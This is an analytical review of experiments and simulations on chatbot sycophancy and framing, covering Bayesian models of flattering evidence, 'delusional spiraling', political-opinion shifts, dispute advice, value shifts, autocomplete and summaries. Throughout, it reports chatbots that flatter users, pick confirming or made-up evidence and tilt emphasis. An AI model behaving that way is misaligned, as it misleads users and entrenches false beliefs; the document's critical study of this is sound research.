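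A user who sees *d* applies Bayes' rule, so their new belief in *h* is *p(d | h)* × *p(h)* ÷ *p(d)*. To get the average new belief, multiply this by how often *d* turns up and add up over all examples:

Σ *p(d)* × *p(d | h)* × *p(h)* ÷ *p(d)* = *p(h)* × Σ *p(d | h)* = *p(h)*.

The two *p(d)* terms cancel, and the probabilities of all the possible examples under *h* add up to 1, so the average belief is the same as before anyone used the chatbot. With an honest chatbot, the average belief in the truth would have risen to 83 percent after three balls from the real bag, and it would have kept rising with more balls.

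The individual user can't see any of this. If they stick to their guess, the balls arrive just as they would if the chatbot were honest and the guess were right.

The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that people state each view as often as they think it likely to be true, so that someone who is 60 percent sure of red says "red" only 60 percent of the time. If they always said what they thought likelier, a single draw from the imaginary red bag would raise their belief in red from 60 to 74 percent on average. A group of such people would drift towards whatever it already favoured, which is worse than staying where it was. The second assumption is that users believe the examples are honest. A user who knew that the chatbot drew only from their own guess would ignore the balls and stay at 50 percent.

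### The 2-4-6 game

Batista and Griffiths tested whether real people behave like this by adapting a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In Wason's version, they propose further triples themselves, mostly ones that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increasing even numbers". In the new version, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the triples, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

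The researchers randomly assigned 557 people to five versions of the chatbot. One picked triples that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, so a person who guessed "goes up by 2" might get 8-10-12. Another picked triples that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third worked through a fixed list of random even numbers, and a fourth had no instructions about how to choose. The table shows the results for these four.

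| Triples | Found the rule (%) | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5 | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9 | +5.4 |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about choosing triples, and 11.8 percent of its users found the rule. With about 100 people in each group, the difference from the default chatbot's 5.9 percent could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign here that praise kept people from finding the rule.

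The default chatbot's users did far worse at finding the rule than people who saw random triples, yet they grew more confident. The random group lost confidence, which was appropriate because seven in ten of them still had the rule wrong. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in those who saw confirming triples and fell by 15.8 points in those who saw disconfirming ones.

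The evidence on discovery is weaker than the evidence on confidence. Batista and Griffiths predicted that confirming triples would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the gap of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance (*p* = 0.143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. Disconfirming triples may have helped so little because a triple like 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but not "increasing even numbers". A random triple that goes down as well as up rules out both.

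More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group. Those who left may well have been the ones who were stuck, but this probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if one in six of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, about 25 percent of the whole group would still have found it.

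The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to mark the answers. They had planned to use a different model but switched because this one was cheaper. An answer counted as correct only if evenness was its sole requirement, so "even numbers going up" was wrong. The default group's 5.9 percent is about six people, so a few marking mistakes could change it noticeably.

Everyone in this game is asked to find the rule, and nobody has reason to wonder whether a rule is the right thing to look for. The experiment is therefore about people's answers and their confidence in them. It bears on framing only indirectly, by showing how people can miss evidence that would have given them reason to reconsider.

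### How a false belief can feed on itself

Some people have become certain of wildly untrue things during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant who first used a chatbot for office tasks, came to believe within weeks that the world was a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, report that the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300. They built a model to test whether sycophancy could produce such beliefs even in a user who reasons without error.

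There are two possibilities in the model, one of them true, and the user starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

- The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief.
- The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.
- It reports one of them. Some of the time it reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, making it up if necessary, and the rest of the time it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
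- The user, who thinks the chatbot is impartial, updates by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that was never sycophantic to one that always was. They counted a simulated user as having spiralled if the user ever became at least 99 percent sure of the false possibility. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common when even one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled, because half had started with the wrong guess. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often at every level.

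It seems natural to blame the made-up evidence, so Chandra and colleagues next tried a chatbot that could report only true items but still chose the more flattering one. Spirals became rarer but continued to increase with sycophancy. The arithmetic for a chatbot that always flatters shows why. When the user states the false view, the chatbot can support it unless both items point to the truth, so it does so 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of the time. When the user states the true view, the chatbot reports misleading evidence only if both items are misleading, which happens 0.4² = 16 percent of the time. If *b* is the user's belief in the false view, the chance of a misleading report is

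0.64*b* + 0.16(1 − *b*) = 0.16 + 0.48*b*.

At *b* = 0.5 this is 40 percent, the same as from an impartial source. It rises above 50 percent once *b* is more than about 0.71, and from then on the conversation tends to take the user further from the truth. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so *b* passes 0.71 if the first three reports are misleading, and it reaches 0.99 once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve.

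Warning users reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. In another set of simulations, the user knew how the chatbot chose its replies but had to infer from the conversation how often it flattered. Far fewer of these users spiralled, but when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, they still did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, the rate fell again because heavy flattery is easy to spot. Among warned users, a chatbot that told only the truth caused more spirals than one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Torres and Allan Brooks, a user who believed they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but the suspicion did not stop their spirals.

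Chandra and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they call them an upper limit on how well people could resist these spirals, on the grounds that nobody reasons better than an ideal Bayesian. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for a hundred rounds and gives every report full weight. Real people ask a friend, look something up or lose interest. A stubborn person, who changes their mind less than the evidence warrants, would also spiral more slowly than the ideal reasoner. The model shows that spirals need no special weakness in the user and that checking a chatbot's facts is not enough to prevent them, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

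### When flattering advice pulls people back

The largest experiment on what people decide after talking to an agreeable chatbot found the opposite of what these models might lead one to expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest, how much to give a stranger and how to revise a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

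The ordinary chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for the way a participant was leaning than against it, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. But participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without its advice. If the advice had entrenched their views, they would have ended up further apart. Counting only shifts that were at least marginally significant, the groups moved closer together in ten tasks and further apart in one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected people to move apart.

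The more sycophantic chatbot brought people's views closer together less than the ordinary one did, but its users still ended up no further apart than people who had no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect a chatbot to flatter them and allow for it, which leaves them with useful information. Flattery beyond the usual level would mislead them, which fits the results for the more sycophantic version. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People's views moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments, and the views of those who used AI at least weekly moved more than the views of those who used it less.

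This explanation also helps reconcile the result with that of the 2-4-6 game, where the chatbot's triples were the only evidence and a confirming triple contained nothing that could count against the guess. The manager's list of ten signs of laziness likewise contains no contrary evidence. In this study, nearly four in ten of the arguments went against the participant's leaning. Whether a chatbot presents any contrary evidence may matter more than how agreeable it sounds.

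Conlon and Schwardmann's result is good news about typical users, but it can't rule out rare cases of serious harm. Even if none of 1,500 people had spiralled, the true rate could have been as high as one in 500, or two million people among a billion users. Each conversation was also about a single decision, with the options laid out in advance. The study measures choices, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would have helped people notice that they were choosing between the wrong things.

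### Political opinions

People have usually made up their minds about politics long before they open a chatbot, which might make them harder to persuade or more eager to hear that they are right. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group talked about gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with one instructed to challenge them, and a third with one given no instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

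In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that a chatbot instructed to validate users made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points greater. These changes are small, though a short chat produced them. The chatbot without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which the researchers had not expected. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about the chatbots people ordinarily use than about chatbots told to flatter.

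The third experiment tested the effects of validation and one-sided facts separately. In it, 1,183 people talked to agreeable or disagreeable versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, some of which supplied facts while others merely agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, the agreeable ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. Without facts, there was no difference. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the persuasion came from the one-sided facts. The sampling model predicts this result, which also matches the hint from the 2-4-6 game that praise alone has little effect.

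Participants also rated the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This counts against the idea that people correct for flattery, at least on subjects they care about, because someone who thinks a source is neutral has no reason to discount its claims.

Other experiments have not found these effects. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Two were sycophantic to different degrees, one put accuracy first, and one had no special instructions. Under pressure from a simulated user, the most sycophantic version kept to the right answer on only 8.7 percent of factual questions, compared with 81.9 percent for the accurate version. Yet people changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they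 talked to. Users of the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence than users of the ordinary one, and they found it less respectful and less satisfying.

With about 50 people per version, this study could easily have missed a change as small as the one Rathje and colleagues report. If each person had given a single answer, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if *d* was at least about 0.56. Using three topics per person makes it somewhat more sensitive. The result makes large effects on opinion unlikely but provides little evidence about small ones.

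Rathje and colleagues also found that agreeable chatbots made people rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested for the same effect in a larger and longer study, in which people discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Users of a sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher than users of a neutral one (*d* = 0.06), and they were not significantly more certain of their views. They were, however, more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. The two studies covered different topics, so they don't directly contradict each other. How much damage flattery appears to do depends a good deal on what it is compared with.

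These political measures all concern opinion and confidence. None of the reported results would show whether someone had gone from seeing gun control as a matter of public safety to seeing it as a matter of liberty.

### Quarrels and the other person's side

People often ask chatbots about arguments they have had with someone who isn't there to respond. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such disputes, involving 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where the poster had been judged to be at fault. They then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or disapproved of them, as the forum had. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it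 was attributed to a person or an AI.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One group used an agreeable chatbot, which endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising. The table shows how the average ratings in the agreeable chatbot group differed from those in the other group.

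| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source significantly changed these effects. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were affected more, which again suggests that people are most easily swayed when they don't suspect bias. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, three quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an agreeable one.

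The effects were smaller for people's own disputes, perhaps because they knew much more about them than any chatbot did. It is also harder to call these effects mistakes, because nobody knew who was at fault in the real disputes, whereas the forum had blamed the poster in the imagined ones. People who became more convinced that they were in the right may have been correct.

A more serious limit is that Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable chatbot only with a disapproving one. A higher average in the agreeable chatbot's group could mean that the agreeable chatbot raised people's opinion of themselves, that the disapproving one lowered it, or both. They left out a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

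The experiments' closest evidence on framing comes from an exploratory analysis of the chatbots' replies. The agreeable replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or to consider how things looked to them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest in an earlier version of their paper that this may narrow users' focus to their own point of view. If so, the chatbot would be changing which considerations users treat as relevant, which is part of how they frame a problem. For example, someone might ask whether they were right to leave a friend's party early. A chatbot could reply that they were tired and had every right to go, or it could ask whether the friend had been counting on them. The second reply might shift the question from what the guest was entitled to do to what the friend needed.

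But this analysis covers what the chatbots wrote, not what their users thought about afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, measured users directly in an experiment with 1,099 people and found no such narrowing. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants no more likely to blame the other person than a conversation with a neutral one did, and no worse at taking that person's perspective.

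This could mean that agreement does little harm and that the earlier effects came mostly from disapproval, which made people reconsider. Or, if people do take neutral replies as approval, both chatbots may have narrowed their users' view equally. Researchers could test these explanations by adding a group who thought about the quarrel without a chatbot, and by asking everyone, before and after, what they believed the quarrel was about.

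## Does a conversation change what people weigh when the chatbot gives no advice?

A chatbot can influence people without taking a side, because every reply mentions some considerations and leaves out others. Suppose someone asks about a better-paid job in another city, and the reply has four sentences on the salary and one on the partner who would have to move too. Each sentence may be fair, but the reader has spent most of the time thinking about money. Rahman and colleagues asked whether ordinary commercial chatbots change which values people prioritize, even when the chatbots are told not to recommend anything.

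### Three strangers' dilemmas

The researchers took three dilemmas from Reddit posts asking for advice. In one, the writer can take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay with a partner in the city they prefer. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the last, a 23-year-old has signed a tenancy agreement for a place two hours from home, but his family is running short of money, and he pays half their rent and does most of the caring for a sibling with a learning disability. In each dilemma, what one person wants conflicts with what others need or expect, and a sensible adviser could recommend either choice.

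Each of the 200 participants worked through all three dilemmas, in an order the researchers varied. For each one, they read the post, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. They did the first and last dilemmas without AI. For the middle one, 150 talked for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash (50 per model) before writing their advice, while the other 50 read a fixed text.

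The chatbots had instructions to act as thinking partners for the participants, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The instructions named no values. Every chat began with the same prewritten message asking what was worth weighing, which kept the chatbot from simply agreeing with the participant's initial view. The control group's text, about 350 words, combined replies from the same three models. It restated considerations already in the post and added none.

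### From ratings to a score

The questionnaire comes from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It consists of short portraits of people and what matters to them, and participants rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Rahman and colleagues divided the 57 portraits into three sets of 19, so nobody rated the same portrait twice. Seventeen portraits in each set count towards the main score:

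- four about openness to change, such as independence, novelty and pleasure
- three about self-enhancement, such as success and power
- five about conservation, which here means security, tradition and keeping to the rules
- five about self-transcendence, which means caring about other people and the wider world

Personal focus combines openness to change and self-enhancement, while social focus combines conservation and self-transcendence. The score is the average rating of the seven personal portraits minus the average rating of the ten social ones. A score above zero means someone gives more weight to their own interests than to their relations with others.

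Say that a participant called Dana fills in the questionnaire before and after talking to a chatbot. (Dana and the ratings are invented.)

| Values | Portraits | Total rating before | Total rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4 | 17 | 17 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Conservation | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | 23 | 23 |

Before the chat, Dana's score is

(17 + 10) ÷ 7 − (20 + 23) ÷ 10 = 3.86 − 4.30 = −0.44,

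and afterwards it is

(17 + 13) ÷ 7 − (20 + 23) ÷ 10 = 4.29 − 4.30 = −0.01.

Dana gave one more point to each self-enhancement portrait and changed nothing else, which raised the score by 0.43. A person's priorities can therefore shift towards personal focus even if they care about others as much as before. A tendency to give high ratings doesn't affect the score, because adding a point to every portrait raises both averages equally.

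The three sets of portraits were not perfectly matched. In a trial with 100 other people, the average rating for a group of values differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, nearly as much as the effects in the main study. The researchers therefore gave the chatbot groups and the control group the same mix of sets at each stage.

### The shift and how it faded

Scores rose more among people who talked to a chatbot than among those who read the text, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.37). None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. All the groups started on the social side of the scale, and the three chatbot groups crossed to the personal side.

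Like Dana, people mainly gave more weight to self-enhancement. Their ratings of the portraits about caring for others changed little, so it would be wrong to say that the chatbots made people selfish. Still, the shift was small to medium, as were the effects in a review Rahman and colleagues cite of 25 experiments that set out to change people's values. Some of those experiments asked people to think of reasons why a particular value mattered.

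By the end of the last dilemma, about six minutes' work for most people, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About a third of the shrinkage came from the control group, whose score rose by 0.11 while the chatbot users' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. All the groups ended somewhat above where they had begun.

Time alone may not explain why the difference disappeared. The last dilemma used a new story, which may have brought other values to mind. The researchers might still have found the shift if they had returned to the job offer. They could also have missed a small lasting effect, because each group had only 50 people and the margin of error on each difference was about a quarter of a point either way.

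### Traces in the advice

The chats also influenced what people wrote. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's advice with the messages from that participant's chatbot and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The second comparison accounts for words that anyone would use about a subject such as a job offer. The advice still shared more of its distinct content words with the participant's own chat, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and was closer to it in meaning. People weren't copying, since the longest run of shared content words averaged about one and a half words.

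Some of the resemblance may come from the chatbot repeating the user's own framing, so it doesn't prove that the chatbots gave people new ideas. A participant who worries about the sibling will probably mention the sibling to the chatbot, and both will then write about the sibling. The amount of overlap also did not explain whose values shifted.

After talking to ChatGPT, people wrote advice that covered a narrower range of ideas, judging by how much the sentences differed in meaning. The results for Claude and Gemini were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The narrowing had also disappeared by the next dilemma.

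People's advice can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, and the researchers found no sign that chatbot users' advice became more similar from one person to the next. When they plotted all the advice from the middle stage by meaning, the dilemma accounted for 81 percent of the variation, while whether people had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or the fixed text accounted for 0.6 percent.

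People's rankings of the four groups of values did not detectably converge either. By the last dilemma, however, the variation in how strongly chatbot users preferred some values to others had fallen by 39 percent relative to the control group. A study of this size could reliably detect only a change of about a quarter or more in the overall spread of people's values, so it could have missed some convergence.

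### What might have caused the shift

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' own leanings caused the shift. Earlier audits found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and well-off populations, which put relatively more weight on personal achievement and independence. Three models from different companies moved people in nearly the same direction, as we would expect if the models shared these leanings. But the same models also wrote the control text. If everything they write reflects these leanings, the control text should have moved the control group somewhat in that direction too, and the experiment would understate the effect.

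A more ordinary explanation is that the chats took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so those participants had more time to think. Another is that they may have encountered more considerations, since a live chatbot, unlike the control text, could raise ones that the post didn't contain. The number of words people received did not predict how far their values shifted, which suggests that the amount of text alone doesn't explain the shift. But word count doesn't measure whether people encountered a new consideration, which can matter more than length.

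The dilemmas could also have contributed. Each is about somebody who has an ambition or wants to get away, and discussing that person's prospects for ten minutes might make anyone think more about success. Talking to a friend might have had the same effect as talking to a chatbot, but the experiment had no group that talked to a person.

Participants were also advising strangers in a single session. Someone deciding whether to leave their own sibling has far more at stake, and might hold their values more firmly or talk to the chatbot for much longer. It's hard to guess which would matter more.

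The biggest gap is that Rahman and colleagues did not score whether people advised taking the job or staying, so nobody knows whether the change in priorities affected the advice. The experiment gives good evidence that a conversation can temporarily change the weight people give to their values, which is one part of how they frame a problem. It doesn't show that people saw a different question in the dilemma or questioned its assumptions.

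### Chatbots that argue for something

Other experiments have used chatbots that argue for a side. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans to rate, from 1 to 8, whether the government should cut or increase defence spending. Participants rated it again after exchanging at least six messages with an OpenAI model that argued for a cut, argued for an increase or stayed neutral.

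Average support fell by 0.44 points after the chatbot that argued for a cut, fell by 0.25 after the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 after the one that argued for an increase. The change in support differed clearly from the neutral chatbot's for the one that argued for an increase, but not for the one that argued for a cut (*p* = 0.41), although the paper's summary describes both as effective. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell whether the neutral chatbot lowered support or people just answered a little differently the second time.

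In their published instructions, Wise and colleagues told both leaning chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user and to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it. Since the two chatbots appealed to the same value and argued for opposite policies, they differed mainly in what they recommended. The result is therefore evidence that persuasion works, which is less surprising than the framing effect Wise and colleagues say they tested. They call the study a test of framing because all three chatbots gave accurate facts and, in their account, differed only in the values they appealed to.

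The paper also reports that chatbots often backfired when they clashed with users' politics, but this claim is weak. It counts 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the pro-spending chatbot as cases of backfiring, but those 32 did not change their ratings. Only seven liberals lowered theirs, and 23 raised them. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 wanted more spending after hearing the case for a cut, compared with 9 of 35 after the neutral chat, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or failed to finish, and people annoyed by the chatbot may have been the most likely to leave.

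Participants explained their views in writing before and after the chat, and these explanations are the most interesting evidence on framing. One conservative first wrote that the defence budget was about right, and afterwards wanted more money for AI so that the country would stay ahead. The researchers recorded this as a change from trust in institutions to modernisation, innovation and security. They say that 71 of 176 liberals, 16 of 57 moderates and 38 of 103 conservatives reframed their position.

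This comes closer than a rating to measuring how people frame an issue, but the totals combine all three chatbots, so they don't show that any of them caused the change. People who explain an opinion twice in ten minutes may well give different reasons the second time anyway. The counts are also unreliable, because the paper says in one place that 36 liberals backfired and gives figures in another that add up to 43.

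*Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased chatbots changed how 299 people divided a city's budget. The biased chatbots used no more persuasion techniques than a neutral one, but they described the choices differently, in terms of security or fairness.

### Writing assistants

An AI can favour one side without any conversation, by finishing people's sentences. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph that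 agreed with the assistant. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards its position.

Those results did not show whether the assistant changed people's minds or only gave them new information. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested this in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in 2026. Of these, 1,485 wrote about standardised tests in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote alone, another received suggestions in favour of testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

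The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect. This supports Rahman and colleagues' finding that interaction has an effect beyond that of reading. It is more convincing than their experiment in one respect, because the list contained the AI's own arguments, while their live chatbots could say things that the control text left out.

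People's opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. Because they chose not to accept any, they may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the effect evidently doesn't require inserting the AI's words. Williams-Ceci offers several explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or infer their beliefs from their own text. Or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind but not the other's. Only this last explanation concerns which considerations people have in mind, and the experiments could not distinguish it from the others.

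The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Scientific American, a person asked whether the death penalty should be legal might see a suggested answer that it should not. Some participants were warned about the bias before they wrote, and others were told about it right afterwards. Neither changed how much opinions shifted, and most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced.

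So warning a manager that chatbots can be slanted may not help much. The warning gives the manager a reason to doubt the arguments they've seen, but it doesn't supply the ones the chatbot left out.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found effects that lasted much longer than the shift in value priorities. They showed 53 people in Hong Kong eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does the job badly, and asked how immoral each was, from 1 to 9. After four of the scenes, participants spent five minutes with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement, arguing for leniency if they had rated the scene above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After the other four, they chatted about unrelated topics, such as whether they preferred cats or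 dogs.

Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, though that result comes from only 26 people. Ratings of the other scenes hardly changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the ratings just after the chat and the later ones could be due to chance.

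The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which complicates the result because unusually high or low ratings tend to become more ordinary when people rate something again, even if nothing has happened in between. The average for scenes followed by unrelated chat could hide this drift, since high ratings moving down and low ones moving up would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation.

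The comparison shows only that people don't change their moral judgements just because they have spent five minutes with a chatbot. Because the chat was about cats, the study can't show how a balanced discussion of the manager and the relative would have affected those judgements, or that neutral chatbots are harmless.

### Summaries that change the emphasis

People often read AI summaries of texts they haven't read, and a summary has to leave out most of the original. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tested whether summaries also change the original's sentiment. Four older models, including GPT-3.5, summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from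 the original's in 21.86 percent of cases.

Most of these changes were modest. Positive reviews often came out neutral, and news interviews mostly moved between negative and neutral. Summaries very rarely turned praise into criticism or the reverse. About 6 percent of them also drew noticeably more on the beginning of a text than on its middle, which matters when a review mentions a serious fault, such as a fire, only later. Alessa and colleagues call a change of tone a change of framing, but this is a narrow kind of framing, and they assumed, without testing, that it would affect readers. They also did not compare the models with people, who change the tone of what they summarise too.

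Newer tools seem to do better. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of articles from 15 American news outlets, made by the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. The summaries were mostly accurate, and they had less political bias and less negative emotion than the articles. A calmer tone is usually welcome, but if an article is alarming because a dam is about to fail, a calmer summary conveys less urgency even if every fact in it is correct.

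A summary's omissions can matter more than its tone. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates underrepresented people who spoke in the middle, and that a speaker's language and party also affected who was left out. Summarising the debates in stages reduced the problem with speaking order but made the differences between parties easier to see. If the only member to ask whether a law was needed spoke halfway through a debate, the summary might omit that question, even if it accurately reported the discussion of how to write the law.

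There is also evidence that a summary's emphasis affects readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four public controversies, with or without an AI summary at the top. Some summaries stressed benefits and others harms. People who saw a summary moved towards its stance in their attitudes, intentions and policy support, compared with people who saw none.

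Even together, these findings don't show that AI summaries are changing how the public sees the news. The researchers wrote a stance into the search summaries, and the browser summaries tended to reduce bias. A direct test would randomly assign people to read either an article or its ordinary AI summary, then ask them what the main issue was.

### Why the results differ

The neutral chatbots appear to have had an effect in one experiment and none in the others, but the researchers measured different things. Teng and colleagues' neutral chats were on a different topic. Wise and colleagues asked for a verdict on one policy, and people can come to care more about achievement without changing their minds about the defence budget. Rahman and colleagues measured priorities but did not score the verdict. A neutral conversation could well change what people weigh without changing most of their decisions,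 particularly when they already clearly preferred one option.

The difference in how long the effects lasted may also have a simple explanation. Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenes two weeks later, so participants could remember an argument about the manager and the relative and apply it again. Rahman and colleagues asked about people's values in general, after an unrelated story, and their participants had no conclusion to remember. An easy check would be to bring the Rahman participants back after two weeks and ask them to advise the person with the job offer again.

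The findings on interaction are more consistent. Chatting moved people further than reading did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, and writing with suggestions moved them further than reading did in Williams-Ceci's. In both comparisons, the two groups may not have taken in the same material for the same length of time.

### An experiment on framing itself

To isolate a change of framing, researchers would have to vary what a conversation emphasizes while keeping its facts the same and leaving out any recommendation. They could give every participant a file of twelve facts about the manager's team and build two chatbots that each mention all twelve. One would start with motivation and spend most of its words on it, and the other would do the same with whatever slows the work down. A group without AI would think about the file for as long as the chats lasted. In two more groups, each person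 would read one other participant's chat at its original pace, to see the same words without taking part.

Everyone would then write down what they thought the manager needed to find out, and choose three of ten further documents to open, among them the payroll, a staff survey and the order log from the scheduling tool. Their choices would show what they think the problem is without requiring them to describe their own thinking. The researchers would also ask whether to pay the bonus and whether young employees are less committed. If the two chatbots' users opened different documents but answered both questions alike, the emphasis would have changed only how they framed the problem.

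A comparison between the people who chatted and those who read the same chats would show what taking part adds. Comparing both groups with the people who thought alone would show whether either chatbot narrowed or widened the search.

Such a study would need to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 between two groups, each needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people,

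or nearly 2,000 for all five. That is about ten times as many as Rahman and colleagues had, though still fewer than took part in the search experiment.

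## Do people examine a problem less once a chatbot has answered?

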